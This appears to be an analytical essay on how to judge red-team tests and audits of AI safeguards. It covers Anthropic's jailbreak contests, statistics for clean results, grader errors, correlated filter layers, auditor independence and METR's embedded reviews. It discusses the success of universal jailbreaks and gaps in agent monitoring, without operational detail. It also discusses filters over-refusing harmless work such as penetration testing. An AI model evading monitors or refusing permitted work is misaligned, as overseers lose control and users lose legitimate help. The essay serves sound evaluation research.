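Anthropic has run two large contests on its classifiers, with different results. In the first, it offered independent jailbreakers up to $15,000 to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single technique. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. To avoid counting casual visitors, Anthropic considered people active only if they had sent at least 15 queries and its classifiers had blocked them at least three times.

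The second contest was open to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days, but four entrants got through all eight questions in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

Anthropic estimates that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on this contest, counting only those who passed at least one question. Counting everyone gives 13,960 people and more than 10,000 hours. The smaller figures are fairer than the larger, more impressive ones, because thousands of people who tried a few prompts and left add little evidence that a safeguard is strong.

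The conditions favoured the attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate people who kept triggering them, although it could investigate real users who did so. The contest was therefore a good test of the classifiers, but it gave a poor estimate of how long the whole system would withstand attack.

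The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the first contest asked only for a universal jailbreak, since a technique that got answers to some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. This is a fair criticism, because reporting that nobody found a universal jailbreak doesn't show whether the best entrant got answers to two questions or nine. For the second contest, Anthropic published how many people passed each question, which is much more useful. Every contest could do this with almost no extra work.

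### The cost of blocking too much

A filter that blocked every request would survive any attack but be useless. The classifiers in Anthropic's first contest refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing to be practical, so Anthropic could not have sold the version that went 3,000 hours without being broken. It then built a version that raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%.

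Anthropic measured a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and reported that it was not statistically significant. But if the true increase is that large, a service with 10 million conversations a day would refuse 38,000 more of them.

An average refusal rate over all traffic also hides which users are refused. Suppose one conversation in 200 is about biological research, and a filter refuses 40% of those and nothing else. The overall refusal rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but the model becomes much less useful to biologists. Testers should therefore measure refusals among people whose work is closest to the forbidden subject, as well as among users in general.

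In cybersecurity, the people a safeguard blocks are often defenders. Fable 5's safeguards block penetration testing, according to SecurityBrief UK. A hospital that wants to test its own network therefore has to use a weaker model or do without, while a criminal may switch to a less protected one. The safeguard may still be worth having, but a developer that reports only the attacks it stopped leaves out its effect on legitimate users.

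### What a test report should contain

Someone who has to judge a test needs at least the following from the report:

- The exact version of the model, the dates, and which safeguards were on. If the developer changed anything during the test, the report should give results from before and after.
- The claim and the pass mark, as the developer wrote them before the test.
- The attackers' skills, hours, computing budget and number of attempts. A bounty should count serious participants separately.
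- What the attackers knew about the defence, whether they could adapt to it, and whether the developer exempted them from bans.
- The results of the same questions without safeguards, and of the same attacks on a model that is known to be weak.
- Separate results for each layer and each kind of harm.
- The best partial success, even if nobody reached the threshold.
- The grader's miss rate on this model, who checked it, and how many answers it declined to grade.
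- Any kinds of attack that the testers left out, and the reason.
- The share of harmless requests that the safeguards refused, both overall and among people who work in the field.
- What the developer repaired, and whether anyone then attacked the repair with something new.

The public version of a report should leave out the attacks. FAR.AI removed the operational details from its report and sent a full copy to the companies before publication. It also offers the full copy on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

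## Working out what a clean result is worth

FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly chosen attack combinations on Claude Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. Some untried combinations may still work, but the bound for clean audit samples limits how many. After 1,000 random draws without a success, a tester can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of the combinations in the pool work.

That sounds reassuring, but the pool has more than 100 million combinations. Even 0.3% of it would be over 300,000 jailbreaks, and an attacker needs only one. If 0.3% of the pool does work, the chance that 1,000 independent draws include at least one success is

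1 − 0.997^1,000 ≈ 95%

After a clean test, an attacker who makes the same effort may therefore still be very likely to succeed. To show with 95% confidence that this attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, FAR.AI would have needed about 58,400 clean draws. A tester who relies on random draws alone has to make about 58 times as many as the attacker, almost regardless of the attacker's budget.

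The 0.3% is also an average over very different attacks. FAR.AI spread its draws over 23 core strategies, or about 43 each, and that many clean draws are consistent with a success rate as high as 6.7% within one strategy. If all the working combinations used the same strategy, an attacker who guessed which one might need only about 15 tries.

The 500 combinations that FAR.AI's expert chose were not random, so the bound does not apply to them. They may still be better evidence than the random ones. On Grok 4.5, the expert's combinations worked 12 times as often as the random ones. If the same ratio held for Fable 5, finding no working combination among the expert's 500 would mean that at most 0.05% of random combinations work. But nobody can check that assumption, because neither search found any on Fable 5.

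Drawing more attacks from the pool never tests the attacks outside it. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol either, but Gleave, who worked on the leaderboard, mentions a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

### Successes that the grader missed

If each attack produces one response and gets one verdict, a grader with FAR.AI's miss rate of 23.6% will catch about 76 of every 100 real successes. These misses also make a clean result slightly weaker. If the grader records no successes in 1,000 attacks, the upper bound on the success rate rises from 0.30% to 0.39%.

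False alarms distort the count in the other direction. Suppose the grader also wrongly flags 2.3% of failed attacks, as FAR.AI's did, and reports 500 successes among 10,000 attacks. If T is the true number of successes, then

0.764T + 0.023(10,000 − T) = 500, so T ≈ 364

The grader missed about 86 real successes but added about 222 false ones. When successes are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can add more successes than a large miss rate removes, which makes the model look less safe than it is.

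These corrections work only if the grader makes the same mistakes on the model in question. If it missed 90% of the successes on a model that came out clean, the bound would be 3%. Which case applies may depend on very few labels. Timm and colleagues had people read 100 responses from GPT-5.5, and the reviewers initially marked five as jailbreaks. The grader had rejected all five, a miss rate of 100%. When the reviewers rechecked their disagreements with the grader, they decided that none of the five was a jailbreak. They may well be right, but adding a third reader would have been an easy precaution.

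A grader's refusals to give a verdict can also hide successful attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed report that their grader declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader judged 167 of the 240 to be successful attacks, so counting all the refusals as failed attacks would have missed these successes.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's figures of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are plain averages: the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. With 63 jailbreaks on Grok and 18 on Gemini, the totals come to about $3,700 and $5,000. But a real attacker can stop at the first success, and 63 variants of one trick are not 63 separate weaknesses. An appendix to the report by Timm and colleagues therefore makes a second estimate:

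cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor

The imagined attacker tests each candidate on 8 requests and drops it unless it works on at least 4. The attacker tests the remaining candidates on 95 more requests and keeps those that work on at least 75% of all 103. If 5% of candidates pass the first check, the average candidate takes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts, which cost about 26 cents at an assumed 2 cents each. If one candidate in 50 works, the attacker spends about $13 to find it, compared with $103 if every candidate gets the full 103 requests.

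The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful candidates resemble each other. To compare two candidates, FAR.AI divides the number of components they share by the number of different components in both, ignoring any that every candidate has. A candidate built from A, B and C and another built from B, C and D overlap by 2/4, or 0.5. For ten equally successful candidates that all overlap by 0.5, the effective number is

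10² / (10 + 90 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

The redundancy factor is 10/1.8, or 5.5, which raises the $13 to about $70. This correction is debatable, because an attacker who draws at random from exactly this pool will find a working candidate just as quickly whether or not the ten are alike. It makes more sense for an attacker whose own pool may lack the idea the ten share.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
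|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

The choice of method matters more for comparing domains than for comparing models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses the plain average, which makes cyber Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. In the second estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where FAR.AI found jailbreaks, perhaps because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried.

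When a search finds nothing, the formula would divide by zero, so FAR.AI enters three successes, the same 3 as in the zero-failure bound, and gets a floor of about $14,200. Every empty cell contains this figure, including Grok's for biology, so equal floors don't show that the safeguards are equally strong. If FAR.AI had run twice as many clean draws, the floor would have roughly doubled without any change to the model.

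Timm and colleagues interpret the floor as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. That is too strong, because the formula calculates an average. If the true success rate were at the upper bound, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding before spending $14,200, and a 10% chance before spending $1,420.

The dollar estimate covers the fees that someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit would pay to use the model. It leaves out the work of building the toolkit, replacing banned accounts and checking whether the answers are right. FAR.AI warns that the estimate measures how hard an attack is to find and is not a market price. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum may pay nothing. The estimate also rises with the developer's prices, so if xAI doubled what it charges for Grok, the model would seem twice as hard to break. Publishing the number of attempts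 alongside the dollar estimate would solve that problem.

### More than one try

Small chances add up over repeated tries, so attack success rates are comparable only if the attackers had the same number of tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per try, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent tries.

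That calculation can overstate the danger, because attackers can get some requests answered much more easily than others. An average of 1% could mean that one request in 100 always gets an answer and the rest never do, in which case 90 tries are no better than one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for cases in between by assuming that the chance of success follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With one such curve (parameters 0.1 and 9.9), the average is again 1%, but attackers get answers to 21% of requests after 90 tries. Testers can show which case applies by reporting results after 1, 10 and 100 tries.

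Repeated tries also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless responses, and these errors are independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would seem to fail on 88% of requests after 90 tries at each. People should therefore read the responses graded as successful attacks whenever a test counts the best of many tries.

### Layers that fail together

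Suppose three layers of safeguards each miss 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.05³, or 0.0125%, of attacks get past all three. If the same attacks beat every layer, 5% do. Out of 100,000 attacks, about 12 would get through in the first case and 5,000 in the second, even though testing each layer separately would give the same results in both. Showing directly that the rate is no higher than 0.0125% would take about 24,000 random attacks without a success.

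For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact share that both miss:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures, which is 0 if they are independent. If each layer misses 5% of attacks, a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 0.25% to 1.7%.

Independent failures are rare even when nobody is attacking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs written separately by different people for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. AI safeguards may also share training data or an underlying model. *SAGE* (2026) concludes that if a shared weakness could defeat every layer 1% of the time,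 adding more layers cannot prove that fewer than 1% of attacks get through.

The simplest way to measure the overlap is to send the same attacks to all the layers, have each layer record its verdict without blocking anything, and count the attacks that every layer misses. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, did this with safeguards for AI agents, which can take actions such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked.

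| Pair of layers | Misses alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| A set of text-matching rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang also added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth. The new rules caught nothing that had got past a combination of three judges, because the judges already blocked nearly everything those rules did. A developer should therefore test a new layer on the attacks that get past the existing layers.

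Yang's attacks did not adapt to the safeguards, so the good result for rules plus a judge is no evidence that they protect against someone who has read the rules. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions on a separate set that covered unfamiliar subjects.

To estimate how often an adaptive attacker would succeed, the tester has to attack the assembled system. Attacking each layer separately produces a different prompt for each, and one layer may catch a prompt that beats another. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that looks for improbable strings of text. It blocked every prompt ending in a machine-generated string of characters but none of 100 fluently worded prompts. When they used results from separate layers to estimate the success rate against all the layers together, the estimate was too low in every comparison with enough data to judge.

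They also ran the same attack several times on a model with no safeguards. Any two runs largely succeeded on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Much of the apparent overlap between layers may therefore come from requests that are easy to get answered. Replacing one layer with a different kind may not help if the model itself answers too readily.

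### Findings per hour of testing

A discovery curve plots the number of different weaknesses a team has found against the hours it has worked. If the curve rises steeply and then levels off, the team may have found most of the weaknesses, or it may have run out of ideas.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats software testing like a survey of insects in a rainforest. An ecologist who has caught many species only once can expect to find many more, while one who has caught every species dozens of times has probably found most of those that the traps can catch. The standard estimate of the chance that the next test finds something new is f₁/n, where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a red team makes 2,000 attempts and finds 40 kinds of bypass, 12 of them once each, the chance is 12/2,000, or 0.6%, and the team can expect another new kind within about 170 more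 attempts.

The method also helps when nobody has found a serious failure, because the team can count lesser discoveries, such as new ways to get a partial answer. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the chance of finding something new is then an upper bound on the chance of finding a serious failure, because a serious failure would also be new. A clean result is therefore weak if the team was still finding new partial bypasses on its last day, and stronger if they had stopped appearing a week earlier.

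But the estimate assumes the next attempts will be much like the previous ones. Böhme found that the estimate worked reasonably well for a program that adjusts its tests to earlier results. An expert who thinks of a new idea departs from past attempts far more than such a program does. In Anthropic's public contest, for instance, all the complete successes came in the last two days.

A flat curve can also result from a weak tester. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven AI models looked for bugs in the same 12 targets. The best found 116 different bugs and the weakest found 4, so a developer that used only the weakest would have seen an almost flat curve with over a hundred bugs still to find. The best model found 51 bugs with the first third of its budget and 65 with the rest, so even it was still finding many, though more slowly.

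False findings can hide a plateau in real ones. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) tracked AI agents trying to break into test websites. In one run, real findings began to level off while false ones kept rising quickly, so a manager who counted unchecked reports would have thought the test was still going well.

A flattening curve is most informative if the team kept up its effort, found weaknesses that someone had planted for it, and tried new kinds of attack near the end. A second team that starts from scratch is a stronger check. If one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the capture-recapture method from ecology gives an estimated total of 20 × 15/10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain undiscovered. If both teams looked in the same obvious places, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

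### Claims that an attack can refute

Some security researchers doubt that any amount of testing can establish that a system is secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that although one successful attack proves a system insecure, no observation can prove it secure, because the attack that breaks it may not have happened yet.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, concludes from this that nobody can refute advice that says a precaution is necessary. One victim who took a precaution is enough to refute the claim that everyone who takes it is safe. But to refute the claim that everyone who skips it is insecure, a critic would have to find someone who skipped it and is secure, and nobody can observe that a person is secure. Herley used a six-letter password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, and a defender of strict password rules could still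 reply that the theft was yet to come.

As a result, precautions accumulate, since any new attack is a reason to add one and no experience counts as a reason to drop any. Herley cites a calculation that someone who followed common advice for 100 accounts would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. AI developers face the same pressure when they add a filter after each jailbreak, which leads to refusals for harmless users. Yang's cloud rules offer a partial remedy, because a developer can at least measure whether a layer adds protection against a stated set of attacks.

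Herley's partial answer is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. A condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because someone defending the measure can always say that the attacker was not motivated enough. The claim about the weapons filter is easy to refute because it sets limits of 40 hours and $2,000. The critic's opposite claim, that a particular skilled team will break the filter within 40 hours, is also testable, because it is false if the team fails.

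This reply works only for the claim as written. Herley warns that defining security as resistance to a certain number of password guesses makes security measurable but doesn't show that anyone will suffer less fraud. Similarly, a filter that survives 40 hours of expert attack protects the public only if real attackers have no more time or skill than those experts had. The developer has to justify the test's budget with evidence about real attackers, such as what they have spent on similar targets.

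Surviving one test is also weak evidence that the filter would hold against every attacker with that budget. If ten comparable teams each spend 40 hours on the filter and all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that another such team succeeds is still 26%. To bring that bound below 5%, 59 teams would have to try and all fail.

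## Choosing who verifies, with what access and at whose expense

A developer that wants a clean result can get one by hiring a weak red team, whose report will truthfully list the attacks that failed. Readers therefore need to know who chose the team, who paid it, what it could see, who decided how it would test, and who could have stopped it from publishing.

An assessor can be independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, a university laboratory that takes no money from a developer may have signed an agreement that lets the developer block its paper, while a commercial firm that works for a fee may be free to publish whatever it finds.

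### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an assessor comes from a study of pollution audits at factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether auditors would report more honestly if the plants no longer chose or paid them.

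The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that audit reports under the existing system were unreliable, even though its rules looked strict. Audit teams needed qualified members and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing a false report could lose its certificate. A proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees at the textile plants that dominated the sample, but plants paid an average of about 24,000 (some $480). At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

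The two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 of them came under new rules, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the work and left a small profit.
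- Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

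Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a very clean result. Under the new rules, the share of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary), and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

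Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firms reported more honestly on plants that hadn't hired them. So the old system produced false reports for reasons beyond attracting dishonest people, and a developer can't show that its assessor is independent by citing the assessor's good reputation.

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee without doing better work. And if plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor get hired even when someone re-checks the work. A developer that adopted only one of the changes, such as a fixed fee, could not cite this experiment as evidence that its assessor is honest.

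Re-checking only a fifth of the readings is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If an auditor falsifies the readings at ten plants and each has an independent 20% chance of a second visit, the colleges will revisit at least one with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

A regulator could set up a similar system for AI red teams, but the re-checks would have to change. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar readings, while two honest red teams may get very different results because one had a better idea. A second team could re-run a random fifth of the first team's attacks and regrade the answers. This would expose invented results but not a lack of effort. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that would help detect a lack of effort, in which whoever commissions the monitoring secretly changes something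 and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could have the developer weaken a test copy of the weapons filter in one respect and see whether the red team notices.

### Seals that attract the wrong customers

Lenient certification can also attract the companies that least deserve it. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* compared websites that paid the company TRUSTe for a privacy seal with other websites, using a security company's tests for problems such as spam and unwanted software. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

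The likely reason is that a well-known honest shop gains little from a seal, while a dubious site gains a lot if the certifier does little checking. Sites with a rival seal, which had stricter entry requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less after seeing the TRUSTe seal, though the comparison doesn't show that the seal made any site worse.

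The same could happen in AI if developers can shop around for assessors. Suppose one assessor breaks most of the systems it tests and another breaks almost none. A developer with strong safeguards can hire either, but a developer with weak ones will want the second. Within a few years, a clean report from the second assessor might suggest that a system's safeguards are weak.

### Four levels of assurance

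Two reports can both be labelled independent audits even if one auditor saw a company's internal records and the other had only a test account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such reports apart.

| Level | Access | Reliance on the company's statements | Resistance to deception | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
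| AAL-1 | Enough to assess a particular system | Heavy | Low | Yes; it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, covering the company as well as its models | Lighter | Better, because the auditor can compare statements with records | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access to all relevant systems and processes | The auditor takes few assumptions on trust | High, but some serious deception might remain | No |
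| AAL-4 | The deepest | The auditor need not trust the company on any important point | The auditor can rule out deception that would change the conclusions | No |

An auditor at AAL-1 might attack the weapons filter through a test account that the developer supplied. At AAL-2, the auditor would also read incident records and interview staff about who can switch the filter off. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish whether customers' requests go through the filter it tested, even if the developer was determined to hide that they don't.

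Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and early pilots. Much of the difficulty is proving that nothing is missing. An auditor can read every log a company hands over without learning whether there are others. To rule out a hidden model, the auditor would need a reliable account of all the company's computing and a way to match it to known training runs, preferably without copying the company's secrets. The auditor would also need many more experts than most auditing organisations employ.

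To keep auditors independent, the proposal would have them disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work on standard terms so that developers can't shop for a friendly one. Auditors would also define their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the company's choices. A nonprofit body modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards, would discipline bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several contributors work for organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that would get more work if developers adopted the proposal, so it isn't entirely disinterested. But its disclosure and cooling-off rules would also restrict those organisations.

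### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR roughly the same access as its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information but can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move in at Anthropic") (2026). Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

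OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay may be reasonable while engineers repair a flaw, but it can do more harm than a redaction if customers start relying on a model before they can read about its weaknesses. Each agreement should therefore set a maximum delay.

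Close access has already helped METR find problems. METR's *Updates* records that one employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in 2026, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. It is useful that one or two people could do this in three weeks, but a system in which one person finds several vulnerabilities so quickly probably has more.

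Under the new arrangements, the developer still chooses the assessor. A month before the Anthropic agreement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges points out that this comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is. Anthropic can end METR's access unless a law or contract prevents it, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

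The charge that METR is too close to AI companies rests partly on its own disclosures. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the audited company. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists, but METR could keep staff who have them off the relevant assessments and say publicly that it does.

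METR is in a stronger financial position. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it should be able to survive losing any one developer's goodwill. But it still needs things that only developers can provide. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners that have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies measure use of their models. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works at Anthropic's desks and on its computers depends on it operationally to some extent. That dependence may be acceptable in return for the access, as long as METR keeps enough other work to be able to end the arrangement.

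Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. In December 2025, it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its corporate clients, so an evaluation that damaged confidence in Claude could also hurt Accenture's business.

METR once rejected the label of auditor, writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR now has much deeper access, but it still has no power to order a repair or stop a release.

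### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review published in October 2026 is a good test of whether METR can criticise a company that controls its access. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The argument combined claims about what the models could do undetected, how likely hidden misalignment was, and how well safeguards would limit the harm. Anthropic also included a review by Claude. A developer's own model may catch mistakes in a draft, but its review is not an outside opinion.

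In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

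METR's agreement with Anthropic is weak evidence that the safeguards work. A model that can't do much damage poses little risk even if every safeguard around it is useless, so the agreement may not carry over to a more capable model. The doubt about detection is just as serious, because a method that would have produced the same reassuring result for a dangerous model has failed the positive control that chemists would insist on.

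Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company redacted nothing, and that they clarified some wording after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. They read only the internal version of the risk report and could not investigate further. Such limited access would seriously weaken a favourable review, but it matters less for their criticism because they found the argument inadequate even on the company's own account of the facts.

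The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Only someone with access to both versions could have pointed out the discrepancy.

### What assessors may publish

Two weeks later, METR published a second set of findings under better terms and with far more redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the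 important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of independence because an assessor who sees only a company's report has few secrets to reveal, while one with wide access will find secrets in most of the best evidence. A better test is whether readers can tell that something is missing. When a company can veto a whole review, the public may never learn that the review existed. Giving assessors the right to disclose that redactions were made prevents this and places very little burden on the developer.

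METR has made similar statements about earlier work. In a comment on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato listed the redacted material, including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement is much more useful than redactions alone, but the reader has to trust the assessor that it is true.

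Redaction is a particular problem for the assessment of Anthropic's research, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders most need to see the evidence when experts could reasonably disagree about what it shows. Cotra (2026) argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. If assessors reach their conclusions from secret evidence, other researchers can't find the mistakes in their methods, and the field can't develop standards.

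Cotra's argument is strongest for methods and weakest for details that would help an attacker. Readers can judge how a red team sampled its attacks without seeing a working jailbreak. If the evidence must stay secret, a second assessor could read it under the same confidentiality terms and publish its own conclusion. The developer should also show an assessor both the redacted and unredacted versions of the developer's report, as Anthropic did for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so that the assessor can judge whether the public version is misleading.

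Access can also change what an assessor concludes. METR staff saw extensive non-public data and the private version of the report for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An assessor who saw only the company's published evidence might never have considered that possibility.

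### Researchers without a contract

Many jailbreaks come from people no developer has hired. They are independent in important ways, because they choose their own methods and have no fee to lose, but they also have the least protection.

A developer can pay outside testers on the condition that they keep their findings secret. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get GPT-5 to answer all ten of the company's safety questions with one universal jailbreak. Its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty call* put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. There are good reasons to keep a working method for obtaining weapons instructions secret, but terms this broad also stop an entrant from telling the public that the safeguard failed, or that the failure was worse than the company thought.

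Researchers who test a product without signing an agreement face a different risk, because the terms of service of most AI products forbid attempts to bypass their safeguards. The developer can close a researcher's account or, in principle, sue. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind companies, and it isn't clear that it covers someone who persuades a chatbot to describe a poison.

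Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers for two commitments in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, protects those researchers' accounts from suspension. The technical safe harbour is at least as important in practice, because a researcher who loses access at the start has no findings to report.

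Criminals could pose as researchers, so a developer can't exempt everyone who claims good faith. But if the developer approves each applicant itself, it can turn away its critics. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet applicants instead. Brundage and colleagues would also limit legal protection to researchers who follow established practice, and keep it narrow enough that people harmed by careless research can still hold someone responsible.

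A researcher who finds a flaw still has to persuade the developer that it matters. The developer is then judging its own safeguards, as Anthropic was when it decided that the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 was minor.

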